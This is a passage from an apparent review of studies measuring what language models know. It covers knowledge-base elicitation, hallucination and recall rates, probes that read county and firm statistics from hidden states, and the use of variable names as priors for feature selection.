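| Subjects | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million | 1.0 million |
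| True | 31 | 75.5 | 92.8 | 68.4 |
| Undecided | 62 | 5 | 6.7 | 30.5 |
| False | 7 | 19.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Subjects found in Wikidata (Wikipedia for the last column) | 37 | 43 | 63 | 57 |

The labels and evidence varied between projects, so small differences in their results mean little. But a larger share of what stronger models write does seem to be verifiable. In samples of similar size, Hu and colleagues could verify 38% of GPT-4o-mini's triples and 78% of those from the larger GPT-4o.

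*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) compares the 75% for GPT-4.1 with the model's 90.2% on MMLU, a widely used exam, and concludes that its factual accuracy is lower than common benchmarks suggest. The comparison is loose, since MMLU is multiple-choice and also tests reasoning. Still, the choice of subjects clearly affects the score. On the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles, 86% of GPT-5-mini's claims were supported, against 68.4% on the random sample.

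### Silence, error and invention

In the audit, reference works neither confirmed nor contradicted almost a third of the model's claims. The demonstration paper for *LLMpedia* calls the model's main failure "silence, not error", though it is the reference works that are silent. The undecided share grew with distance from the starting point, Vannevar Bush. One link away, Wikipedia supported 94% of the claims and left 4% undecided. Six links away, it supported 56% and left 43% undecided. The refuted share never rose above 2%.

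Wikipedia had no article on 433 of the 1,000 sampled subjects. For 311 of these, the vetted websites had usable evidence, which supported 57.6% of the claims and refuted 0.6%. The other 122 could not be checked.

On the subjects that Wikipedia covers, GPT-5-mini would be right 68% of the time if every undecided claim were false and about 99% of the time if every one were true. The researchers lean towards the higher figure and argue that the model has knowledge that the evidence doesn't cover. In one example that supports this, Wikipedia confirmed four of ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and the vetted websites confirmed five of the other six.

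But the refutation rate would also be low if the model had invented the claims, because hardly anybody publishes a denial of a detail that a model has made up. According to the demonstration paper, the evidence cannot separate obscure knowledge from plausible hallucination. Ghosh and colleagues drew triples at random from GPTKB v1.5 until they had 50 that they could not confirm by hand. In 32 of these, the object was wrong, though usually closely related to the right one. For example, GPT-4.1 named William McKinley, who died in 1901, as the current representative of an Ohio congressional district. The 50 include triples that the evidence contradicted, so they don't show how many merely undecided claims are false, but errors this close to the right answer are easy to overlook when there is little source material.

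Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, tested whether models invent facts by asking three of them about 100 things that do not exist, such as the Valdora Strait. GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

Models also leave out many facts. For real subjects, the same study compared the triples from 20 models with facts drawn from Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages per subject. It measured precision, the share of a model's statements that the sources support, and recall, the share of the sources' facts that the model covers. No model's recall exceeded 35%. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, 92.8%, but its recall was only 8.9%.

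Recall was low partly because the prompt, taken from GPTKB, suggests listing five or ten facts for less popular subjects, while the sources yielded about 110 per subject. But asking for more facts raised GPT-5.4's recall only from 21% to 27%. More reasoning also helped one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its recall rose from 17% at its lowest reasoning setting to 31% at its highest, and the number of subjects for which it returned nothing fell from 90 of 500 to 15. A model that lists no facts about a subject may therefore still have some stored, much like the models that needed to think before they could recall facts on WikiProfile.

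### One river under five names

A language model has no fixed identifier for a thing, only words for it, so the same thing can get several entries. GPTKB has separate entries for "Elbe", "Elbe River", "River Elbe", "river Elbe" and "The Elbe River". Three give the river's length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km. Hu and colleagues had merged duplicates only among people, where a shared birth date narrows the search. The opposite mistake also occurs, with one entry mixing facts about the city of Munich and the film *Munich*.

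GPTKB 2.0 deals with both problems during the crawl by giving each thing a number and a short description. When a new name comes up, the program finds the five existing entries with the most similar names and has a model decide whether the name refers to one of them, using the triple in which it appeared as context. For example, if Munich is a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric, it must be the film. This reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million things and kept apart 309 university departments that are all called "Faculty of Law". It also reduced the number of listed eurozone members from 365 to 30, though the actual number is 21. Hu and colleagues checked 100 cases in which the program had merged two different names and found that 9 were wrong.

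A model's answers can still be inconsistent with each other after names are cleaned up. If one person is another's spouse, the reverse is also true, but GPTKB v1.5 contains both statements for only 16% of its marriages. Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for 100 of the missing statements. It gave the right name for 9, gave no answer for 13, and made up a name for the other 78.

Repeating a crawl also gives a different list. Repeated runs on ancient Babylon with the same model and settings shared only about a third of their exact names, although more than half had a close match in meaning. This weakens a striking result in *LLMpedia*, that only 7.3% of all subjects appeared in the first 120,000 articles of all three models. Those 20,417 shared subjects are about a sixth of each model's list. *LLMpedia* attributes the small overlap to real differences in knowledge, but some of it is probably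 chance, and some comes from stopping each model early.

### A map for people who want predictions

A knowledge base of this kind lets a researcher see what a model tends to know before using it for prediction. Ghosh and colleagues sorted 1,000 entities from GPTKB v1.5 by topic and found 60% in the humanities, 24% in the arts, 7% in business and 0.2% in the social sciences. Of the nationalities listed in the knowledge base, 31.5% are American and about 1% are Chinese, and 22% of the companies are in the United States, compared with 4.5% in China. Accuracy was highest for locations, at 75.7%, and lowest for business and sports, at 68.9% and 67.5%. The researchers attribute this to facts in those two fields being more numerical and going out of date faster. GPT-4.1's estimates about Chinese firms are therefore likely to be less reliable than its estimates about American cities.

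Some of the gaps come from the method. Health made up 0.0% of the sample, but GPTKB follows up only on named things, such as people and films, and its prompt tells the model to return nothing for anything else, which generally includes symptoms. GPTKB also leaves out how strongly one quantity affects another, which you need to set a prior and can't easily express as a triple. A model may also leave out facts it has learned. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, which Giordano and Razniewski think may be a side effect of safety training.

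None of these studies tests whether a model predicts better in the areas where its listed facts are more accurate. Researchers could now check this for a particular task with the tool from *GPTKB Studio* (2026), which builds such a knowledge base from any model on any topic. The paper warns that the result is a lower bound on what the model knows and that its triples may be false. Before using a model to estimate house prices in small Polish towns, for instance, a researcher could have it write out what it knows about those towns and compare a sample with official records. The model's estimates deserve little weight for towns where it has few facts or wrong ones.

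## Estimating statistics about places and firms

Predicting house prices in small towns requires numerical facts, but LAMA tested models almost entirely on names. Numbers are also harder for a model to learn, because many statistics appear only in an official table that hardly any other text repeats. Researchers have tested whether language models can still estimate such figures, and whether asking for them directly works best.

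### Telling the model where it is

Language models estimate statistics about a place poorly when the prompt gives only its latitude and longitude. In *GeoLLM*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further on labelled examples) to rate population density from 0.0 to 9.9. Given only the coordinates of a point in midtown Manhattan, the model answered 5.2, when the correct rating was 9.0. It answered 9.0 when the prompt also included the address and the ten nearest named places with their distances and directions, such as "0.7 km North: Columbus Circle". The researchers took this added information from OpenStreetMap, a free online map.

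The scores here are r², the square of the correlation between estimates and true values, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relation and 0 for none. On population density around the world, GPT-3.5 scored 0.22 with coordinates alone and 0.73 with the full prompt. Deleting the coordinates from the full prompt lowered the score only to 0.72. Nearly all of the accuracy came from the place names, presumably because people write about places by name.

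The table gives r² after fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled places. The nearest-neighbour method averages the true values of the five closest labelled places. The last column shows results for a model trained on satellite images of lights at night, a common stand-in for economic activity.

| Quantity | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | Nearest neighbours | Night lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
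| Population density, worldwide | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Household wealth, 48 countries | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Women's body mass index, 48 countries | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Mean income, US postal areas | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Home value, US postal areas | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.14 |

Across all tasks, GPT-3.5 improved r² by 70% over baselines that use only location or other information in the prompt. One of those baselines also learned from the place names, starting from scratch. Manvi and colleagues argue that a language model can beat such baselines only by using what its weights already contain. Their argument resembles the control for BERT that used a network with random weights. It is also supported by the result for GPT-2, a much smaller model fine-tuned in the same way as Llama 2, which scored only 0.18 on population density.

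The labels still mattered a great deal. With the ten closest labelled places in the prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 scored 0.53 on population density. The fine-tuned version scored 0.80 on the same test places. The results also can't separate recall from prediction, because home values by postal area are public and some may have been in GPT-3.5's training data.

### Written answers against hidden states

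Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which makes it hard to know what information the model held beforehand. *Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025), a Bank of England working paper, keeps the weights fixed and compares the number a model writes with the number a linear probe can extract from its hidden states.

Their data cover 46 statistics on 3,142 US counties, 401 German districts, 374 UK districts, 244 EU regions and 1,986 listed US firms. The regional figures are from 2019 and the firm figures from 2022. For each one, the researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence, "The {variable} in {region} in {year} was", for example "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". Their main model was Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They read the number from the model's continuation, and for the probe they took the hidden state at the last word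 of the prompt, from the 25th of the model's 32 layers. This is a list of 4,096 numbers, h₁ to h₄₀₉₆, and the probe's estimate is

estimate = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

Ordinary regression would choose the weights w that minimise the squared errors on the labelled counties. With more weights than counties, it could fit every label exactly and still be useless on new ones. The researchers used ridge regression, which minimises

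sum of squared errors + α × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w₄₀₉₆²)

The second term penalises large weights. The larger α is, the closer the estimates stay to the average. The researchers chose α by testing 50 values within the training data.

To test the probe on counties it had not seen, the researchers divided the states into five groups, trained on four and estimated the counties of the fifth, then rotated the groups. They repeated this 25 times. For the EU, they left out whole countries in the same way.

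Their main score is the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values, which is 1 if both put the counties in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It measures how well a method distinguishes high-rent counties from low-rent ones, but doubling every estimate would not change it. They chose it because some of the written answers were very far from the true values.

| Statistic | Written answer | Linear probe |
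|---|---|---|
| Average house price, UK districts | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Population, US counties | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Unemployment rate, EU regions | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Total assets, US firms | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Income per person, US counties | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue, US counties | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Price-to-book ratio, US firms | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| School leavers qualified for university, German districts | 0.07 | 0.65 |
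| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Investment per employee, German districts | −0.05 | 0.12 |

The probe scored higher than the written answers on 39 of the 46 statistics, lower on six, and the same on one. The written answers did best on the statistics that people quote most. Llama often wrote a county's exact population, especially for large counties. On rarer statistics, its answers clustered on a few values, much as BERT kept naming the same few cities. The probe's estimates did not cluster, but they did not reproduce exact figures either.

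Buckmann and colleagues suggest that training a model not to make things up may also have made it less inclined or less able to guess. Llama may have enough general knowledge of a county to estimate its overdue mortgages, even if that figure was not in its training data.

On the county and firm data, the probe's estimates beat the written answers by an average of 0.16 in rank correlation for both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. For the smaller model, much of this lead came from two statistics, businesses per 100,000 people and firms' cost-to-revenue ratio, on which the written answers were no better than random. Without those two, the average lead is about 0.10. The probe's estimates improved steadily with model size, more consistently than the written answers did.

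### How many labels the probe needs

The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on the true values for about four fifths of the places, while the model was given none when it wrote its answers. Buckmann and colleagues therefore retrained the probe on much smaller samples. With 25 labelled places it still beat the written answers on most statistics, but its average lead was only 5 points. On average, then, Llama's written answers were about as accurate as this probe would be with somewhat fewer than 25 labels. Gao and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a measure they call the equivalent sample size.

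The researchers also tried putting five solved examples in the prompt and, separately, telling the model to think carefully before answering. On average, neither method did better than prompting with the unfinished sentence.

Thinking helps models recall facts, but QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen 2.5 32B, did not consistently give better estimates than Qwen 2.5 in a test on 500 places or firms per statistic. It did much better on the three county statistics where Qwen 2.5 was worst. When QwQ estimated overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, its reasoning covered the national rate, the effects of Hurricane Sandy and the state of the local economy. A probe on the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 beat both models' written answers on most statistics. QwQ also used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for Qwen 2.5.

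QwQ dates from early 2025, and reasoning models have improved a great deal since. Outside researchers cannot repeat the comparison on the strongest models unless the developers give them access to the hidden states, which are not public. The study shows that a probe can get more from small open models than their written answers contain, but it does not establish whether the same is true of frontier models, which recall far more.

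### Does the probe read knowledge or learn it?

A probe's estimate combines what the hidden states contain with what the probe learned from the labels, and the two are hard to separate. Researchers usually keep probes linear for this reason. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives the standard justification that a linear probe is simple enough to read what a state encodes without learning the task itself. But a linear probe with 4,096 inputs and 2,500 labelled counties can still learn a lot from the labels.

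The hidden state for a county might contain only its location, and a probe could still learn from its training labels that rents are high along the coasts. The knowledge about location would then come from the language model, and the knowledge about rents from the labels. Gurnee and Tegmark found in 2023 that a linear probe on the hidden states of Llama 2 could estimate where a landmark is, when an artwork came out and when a historical figure died. Later work by others, cited by Buckmann and colleagues, found that larger models represent places more accurately, and that altering these representations changes what a model writes.

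The probe was tested on states left out of its training, so it can't simply be giving each county roughly the average of its own state. For every statistic except population, it also ranked counties within a state better than the written answers did in most states with at least 50 counties, which shows that it picks up more than the difference between rich and poor states.

Even when whole states are left out of training, the probe can learn from the remaining labels how types of county differ. For example, it can learn from Ohio and Georgia that suburban counties have higher incomes than rural ones, then apply that rule in Texas. A left-out county may also lie just across a state border from a labelled one. The firms were not grouped, so the probe could learn from some banks and be tested on others.

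This also does not settle whether Llama had read the figures. All the data predate the models' 2023 training cutoffs, and the researchers chose them partly to see whether the models could recall exact values. The probe did not reproduce exact values, which is some evidence against word-for-word memory, but a vague memory of a published table would produce the same smooth estimates as a good guess.

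Some results suggest that the probe uses information specific to the statistic. On the regional data, it did better when the prompt named the statistic than when it gave only the place and year, so including a term like "unemployment rate" changes the model's hidden states in a way that helps the probe. On the firm data, the two prompts worked about equally well for most statistics, so the probe may rely mostly on general information there, such as a firm's size and industry.

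The study's main comparison lacks a baseline that learns from the same labels without a language model, such as the nearest-neighbour method in *GeoLLM*. Such baselines can come close to a probe's accuracy. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe that predicted whether a model's answer was correct beat the best baseline built from the question alone by at most about 3 points of accuracy. For counties, the probe had labels and the model it beat by 16 points did not, so only part of that advantage comes from Llama.

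### Estimating without labels for the statistic

If a model's hidden states stored all quantities in the same form, a probe trained on some statistics could read another without any labels for it. Buckmann and colleagues tested this by training a small neural network on all but one of the statistics in a dataset, then using it to estimate the remaining one. The network usually did worse than the model's written answers. Training on UK and European unemployment to estimate US unemployment also gave worse results on average, sometimes by a wide margin.

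They then added the model's own written answers for the missing statistic to the training data, treating them as true values. The network now beat the written answers on almost every statistic, by 7.2 points on average. A network can be more accurate than the answers it learned from if its training stops early. If Llama's estimate is too high for one county and too low for a similar one, the network learns the pattern they share before it learns the individual errors. Stopping early doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction, so if Llama underestimates rents in every rural county, the network will learn to do so too.

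The method still needs a lot of real data. The training set contained the true values of the other statistics for the same places, so the network could learn which counties have high incomes before it estimated their rents. A researcher who has no figures for a region cannot use it this way.

### Filling gaps in real tables

The most practical test was filling in missing values. In each of their five datasets, the researchers hid 10% to 50% of the values in one, two or five columns, then filled the gaps with three standard statistical methods. They repeated this after adding 25 columns that summarised Llama's hidden states for each place or firm. The added columns consistently reduced the errors, by 14% on average for US counties. The comparison is fair because the methods had the same true values to learn from both times, so the improvement shows what the language model adds.

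The researchers hid the values at random, but real data is probably missing more often for small or poor places. Models tend to know less about these places, so the benefit in practice could be smaller.

Statistical offices often publish a figure for a state but not for its counties. Buckmann and colleagues trained the probe on state-level figures and applied it to counties. With only 51 training examples, the probe beat the model's written answers on most statistics. In the US data, it also did better than giving every county its state's figure, but not on many of the German statistics. For county population, it did worse than random guessing.

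### Letting the data set the scale

Other studies also get better results when a model supplies information about places and a separate regression turns it into numbers. In *CityLens*, Liu, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed 17 models satellite and street photographs of neighbourhoods in 17 cities and asked for statistics such as house prices and life expectancy. Most of the direct estimates had a low or negative R², meaning they were little better than always predicting the average, or worse. Many drifted towards the city-wide average. The researchers also had the models score each street photograph on 13 visible features, such as greenery and pavements, and trained a regression on the scores. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, then reached an average R² of 0.34, still below the 0.42 of UrbanVLP, a model designed for city images.

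In *GeoReg*, Ahn, Han and colleagues (2025) asked a language model only whether a feature of a region, such as night-time light or distance to the nearest port, rises or falls with the quantity they wanted to estimate. They estimated regional output, population and education in South Korea, Vietnam and Cambodia from 26 such features and only three or five labelled regions. They asked GPT-3.5 about each feature five times, and if at least three answers agreed on a direction, the regression had to give that feature a weight with the same sign. This method beat the alternatives, which included GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on the few labelled regions with *GeoLLM*'s prompts, in 87% of comparisons on average. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that models are more accurate about the direction of a relation than about its size.

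### Poorer and less connected places

How much a model can add to an estimate depends on how much people have written about the place. Manvi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's errors were about 16% larger in the less densely populated half of their test places and 11% larger in the poorer half. They call this moderate, preliminary evidence of bias. They also noticed that GPT-3.5 generally did poorly where the baselines did, so some places may be hard to estimate by any method.

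*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) found the same pattern between countries. It used a survey that asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and how many others in their country they thought would do so. Four models predicted each country's average answer to the second question. Given only the country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku missed by 7.6 percentage points on average. When the prompt also gave the share of people who said they would contribute, the average error fell to 5.4 points. With all the information the study had on each country, Claude did about as well as a regression trained on the other countries' results.

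All four models made larger errors for countries with lower incomes and less internet access. National income explained between 11% and 27% of the variation in a model's errors, and internet access explained between 8% and 24%, so most of the variation has other causes.

Powdthavee and Geiger tested whether the models had memorised the survey by swapping the country names in the prompts and leaving the other information in place. The errors changed by less than one point, so the models were relying on that information. This is good evidence about the full prompts but not about the prompts that contained only a country's name, where a model can use only what it associates with the country. The models are most useful with these short prompts in countries where nobody has run a survey, but those are often the countries where the errors are largest.

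Recall is also uneven. *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies. In one, the WorldBench benchmark, models recalled facts about low-income and non-Western countries substantially less well than facts about Western ones. In the other, models estimated objective quantities reasonably accurately, but rated people in richer regions more favourably on traits such as intelligence and work ethic.

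### Neighbourhoods without names

Abrar and colleagues tested language models on a task where recall could hardly help. They used the locations of 976,652 mobile phones in 2021 to measure how people move around in 8,756 small neighbourhoods of Atlanta, Los Angeles, Miami and San Francisco. The phone data are proprietary, so the answers were almost certainly not in any model's training text. The prompt named the metropolitan area but not the neighbourhood, which it described by features such as income, age structure, car ownership and public transport, along with each feature's rank within the area. The model had to say whether a measure of movement, such as total distance travelled, was low, medium or high.

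Averaged over eight measures in four cities, the best language model was right 43.5% of the time, compared with 58.0% for the best conventional model and 33% for random guessing. This gap between the two models is expected, because the conventional model was trained on the other neighbourhoods and the language models had no examples to learn from. The 43.5% figure slightly overstates the language models' accuracy, because the researchers picked the best one for each measure and city after seeing the results. The open-weight Gemma 3 27B was the best language model in 20 of the 32 combinations of measure and city, ahead of larger commercial models such as GPT-5.1.

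The language models were right about half the time on how widely people range across the city, but no better than chance on how varied their routes are. Conventional models also did comparatively badly on route variety but still reached 53%, so the neighbourhood features contained some information that the language models missed.

The researchers also asked the models whether each feature raised or lowered the outcome, and compared the answers with regressions on the phone data. The models often got the broad direction right, but they tended to give a feature the same direction for every measure of movement and in every city, even where the real relations differed. This included features that describe protected groups, such as race. A researcher who used these answers as priors would be assuming that each feature affects movement in the same direction in Miami as in San Francisco.

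## LMPriors and the use of variable names as prior knowledge

In *GeoReg*, a language model supplied only the direction of each feature's effect, and a regression did the rest. Choi and colleagues at Stanford had proposed a more general version of this idea in 2022. Their method, LMPriors, uses a language model to turn the text that comes with a dataset, mainly the names and descriptions of its variables, into a prior for another learning program.

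### The case for a task-specific prior

The most common priors in machine learning need no knowledge of the subject. Ridge regression, which Buckmann and colleagues used for their probes, pulls every weight towards zero, which amounts to assuming that effects are small. The Lasso also sets many weights to exactly zero, which amounts to assuming that few variables matter. Neither assumption helps identify which variables matter. In a table about commuting, the Lasso treats household vehicles and favourite colour alike until the data show a difference.

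Choi and colleagues argue that every learning method needs some assumption about where the data come from. They cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all prediction methods do equally well when averaged over every possible source of data. Analysts therefore routinely bring in outside knowledge. For example, they drop columns that can't matter and rule out negative predictions when the outcome is an age. Doing this by hand is subjective, and it is hard with thousands of variables.

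In the paper's notation, a learner f takes a dataset and returns an estimate, such as the weights of a regression. The metadata D_meta are the names, descriptions and other text that f ignores. A prior P uses the metadata to turn f into a new learner f̃, which favours results that agree with the text:

P(D_meta)(f) = f̃

LMPriors uses a language model as P, a role the analyst ordinarily fills. The definition of P is broad enough to cover both dropping a column and changing a reward, so each task needs its own procedure. All the experiments used davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Each prompt described the task and gave a few solved examples, most with a short explanation, before the new case.

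### Turning yes or no into a score

The feature selection recipe asks GPT-3 about one variable at a time. For the commuting task, the solved examples included favourite colour (not important) and educational attainment (important, because education gives people more choice of where to work). A program then adds the name and description of a new variable and looks up the probabilities that GPT-3 gives to the two possible answers, yes (Y) and no (N):

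score = log P(Y | prompt) − log P(N | prompt)

It keeps the variable if the score is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose the variable is the number of vehicles a household owns, and GPT-3 gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.20 (invented figures). The score is log(0.60/0.20), or 1.10. If the number of bedrooms gets 0.10 for "yes" and 0.70 for "no", its score is −1.95. A threshold of 0 keeps the vehicles and drops the bedrooms. The scores don't use the commuting data, so they are the same for ten rows as for a million. Because the program scores each variable separately, it will keep two columns that carry the same information.

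### Feature selection on mixed tables and census data

In the first experiment, Choi and colleagues added the columns of one public dataset to another, for example wine measurements to data on house prices. In three of four such mixtures, GPT-3's scores separated the two sets of columns completely. In the fourth, which combined breast cancer and census data, GPT-3 gave high scores to census columns such as age and gender. The researchers consider these choices sensible, since age and gender matter for breast cancer. But the ages in that table belonged to census respondents, not the patients, so they were noise, and a method that uses only names cannot detect this.

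Removing columns by score also improved predictions. Adding 30 tumour measurements to a table for predicting income lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 85.1%, and the selection restored it to 89.5%. In three other mixed tables, it recovered between about half and all of the lost accuracy. These test sets were tiny. The income test had about 114 rows, so the whole gain was five more correct predictions.

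The second experiment used the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to predict whether Californians commuted for more than 20 minutes. LMPriors used GPT-3's scores to select 59 of 281 variables. The table gives the accuracy of four standard classifiers. MRMR is a statistical method that looks for variables related to the outcome but not to each other.

| Variables used | Random forest | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Boosted trees |
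|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 from earlier work | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| All 281 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Random choice of 59 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Lasso | – | 0.95 | 0.96 | – |
| MRMR | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| LMPriors | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

According to the paper, LMPriors outperforms all the baselines, but it only ties with the Lasso on the two classifiers where the researchers tried both. Its one large gain over using all the variables is with the random forest.

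The 95% accuracy for commuting is also surprisingly high, possibly because the survey's public files record when people leave for work and when they arrive, and the difference is the commute. Choi and colleagues list four columns that they removed, and neither of these is among them. Their presence would explain why the two linear classifiers, which can subtract one column from another directly, did so much better than the random forest with all the variables. If so, much of GPT-3's success came from rating two obviously relevant columns as relevant.

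### Causal direction and a robot near water

A correlation between altitude and rainfall does not show which affects the other. The Tübingen cause-effect pairs are about 100 small datasets of this kind, each with two variables and a label for the direction. To get a prior, Choi and colleagues gave GPT-3 the names and descriptions of both variables and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. They combined this with RECI, a statistical method that compares how well each variable predicts the other:

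log odds of x → y = log [P(x → y) / P(y → x)] from GPT-3 + the same log ratio from RECI

Suppose RECI gives a probability of 0.4 that altitude affects rainfall, and GPT-3 gives 0.9 (again invented figures). The odds are 0.67 and 9, and their product is 6, or a probability of 86%.

RECI alone found the right direction for 58.7% of the pairs, GPT-3 alone for 83.5%, and the two together for 84.5%. Adding the data gained about one pair over GPT-3 alone, so nearly all of the combined result comes from the variable names. The best purely statistical method the researchers knew of had reached 83.3%. One of the prompt's solved examples, on altitude and radiation, resembled the test pairs about altitude and weather. *Causal Parrots* (2023) notes that the dataset's creators do not guarantee that all its labels are correct.

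The third task was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. A simulated robot had to cross an island to a goal, and the rewards did not penalise it for entering the water. The researchers told GPT-3 that the robot was not waterproof and asked it whether entering a square at a given distance from water was good, neutral or bad. Its probabilities for these answers became extra rewards of −1, −0.3, 0.6 and 0.95 for distances of 0 to 3 squares. Over ten training runs, the extra rewards cut the average number of steps into the water from 8,278 to 2,917, and the robot learned the best route with or without them. But the researchers had supplied the key fact, and anyone who knew it could have written similar numbers by hand.

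### From triples to relationships between variables

Choi and colleagues cite the LAMA study by Petroni and colleagues, among others, as evidence that language models hold world knowledge. They write that some language models are competitive with question-answering systems that have access to an oracle knowledge base. This combines two separate results. BERT-large nearly matched a relation extractor that had help from an oracle, but it did much worse than the question-answering system, which had no such help.

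An accurate summary wouldn't have supported the method much better. LAMA mostly tests fixed facts about named things, but whether the number of vehicles predicts commuting time depends on the population, and the link may disappear once the table also includes income. LAMA's common-sense questions are more relevant, but they concern kinds of things rather than how one variable changes with another.

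The regularities behind many of BERT's guesses offer better support, because choosing predictors requires general associations of this kind. Only tests on tables can show whether a model has the right ones for a given table. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, concluded that the models of the time could answer causal questions from existing knowledge but could not yet discover new knowledge satisfactorily. The altitude pairs clearly test existing knowledge.

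### Later tests of feature selection

In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) tested the idea on 14 small datasets with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2. The simplest of their three methods asks the model to rate each variable's importance from 0 to 1, given only the names of the variable and the outcome. They then trained a simple model on the top 10% of variables, the top 20% and so on, and averaged its performance across these subsets.

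They describe the results as competitive with the Lasso and similar methods. In their results, GPT-4's ratings beat a random choice of variables on all 14 datasets but beat the Lasso on only three. The gap with the Lasso was often small, which is impressive for a method that never uses the data. GPT-4 was also much more reliable than the smallest Llama 2. When they replaced the variable names with labels such as "feature_1", GPT-4 did worse than random selection on 11 of the 14 datasets. They also reran LMPriors on Llama 2, and it did about as well on average as their own methods.

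Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, found a clearer advantage for statistical methods. They gave two open models the names of the variables in six datasets, with simple summaries such as averages and ranges. On the three datasets with numerical outcomes, the variables chosen by Llama 3.3 70B gave an average R² of 0.68, and those chosen by the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B gave 0.57. The statistical method MRMR reached 0.69 with fewer variables than Llama chose, and using every variable gave 0.70.

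Memar and colleagues also tested how much the names contribute, keeping the number of selected variables the same. With real names, Qwen's choices gave an average R² of 0.56 on numerical outcomes. This fell to 0.36 with meaningless names and to about 0.40 when they gave each column another column's name. On a house-price dataset, swapping the names lowered R² from 0.89 to 0.54 because Qwen still chose plausible names, which now belonged to the wrong columns. Names had a much smaller effect on yes-or-no outcomes.

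Neither study includes a current frontier model, so the gap between language models and statistical methods may have narrowed. Part of it will probably remain when there is plenty of data, because a variable's name can't show how strongly it is related to the outcome in a particular population. Names are most useful when there are no data, and Jeong and colleagues suggest using them to decide which medical tests or survey questions are worth paying for.

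A little data can be combined with the language model's knowledge. LMPriors drops a variable if its score is too low, which amounts to a prior that no amount of data can change. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026) describes a softer method, LLM-Lasso, in which a language model's importance ratings adjust the Lasso's penalty on each variable, so a poorly rated variable can still enter the regression if the data support it strongly. LLM-Lasso uses cross-validation, which tests settings on held-out parts of the data, to set how much weight the ratings get. According to the paper, this choice is noisy and can give the ratings too much weight. The paper's own method uses the ratings to set the prior probability that each variable belongs in the regression. Other researchers have language models write numerical priors for the coefficients.

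### Public datasets and what the models had read

The main objection to the LMPriors results is that GPT-3 may have read about the test datasets in training. According to *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026), datasets from the usual public repositories are almost certainly in models' training text. In a test for memorised datasets, *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) found that a newer model could reproduce withheld labels from a well-known breast cancer dataset almost perfectly. Having read the tutorials that Zou and Liu mention would be enough for a model to choose variables, even if it did not remember the rows.

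The objection is just as serious for causal direction, because the Tübingen pairs and their labels are public. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, studied the related task of drawing a diagram of which variables cause which, though they did not test the Tübingen pairs. GPT-4 could reproduce parts of several standard diagrams from little more than the dataset's name. A method based on a language model scored 0.93 out of 1 on one of these, called Asia, but 0.54 on a diagram of Alzheimer's disease that experts published after the model's training. Combining the model's answers with data raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67. That diagram may also be harder, since the five experts who made it disagreed a good deal.

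For feature selection, Jeong and colleagues have the best evidence against memorisation. Four of their 14 datasets appeared after the models' training cutoffs, and GPT-4 beat the Lasso on one of these and on two of the ten older ones. If memory of the datasets explained its success, it should have done noticeably better on the older ones. It also chose variables well for three tasks that the researchers built from hospital records with restricted access. For causal diagrams, *DMCD* (2026) likewise found no evidence that its method, which starts from variable names and descriptions, relied on memorised answers.

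These replies make it unlikely that memorised datasets explain all the results, but the new tables still covered familiar subjects, such as used cars and basketball. Plenty of older text explains what makes a car expensive, so a model can rate the variables without having seen the table. LMPriors is meant to use this kind of knowledge, so a variable that hardly anyone has written about would be a much harder test.

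## Datasets the model has already seen

In LMPriors, GPT-3 only chose the variables, and a conventional program learned from the data and made the predictions. Many researchers instead have the language model make the predictions. Contamination is then a more serious problem, because a model whose training data included the table may have stored the answers too.

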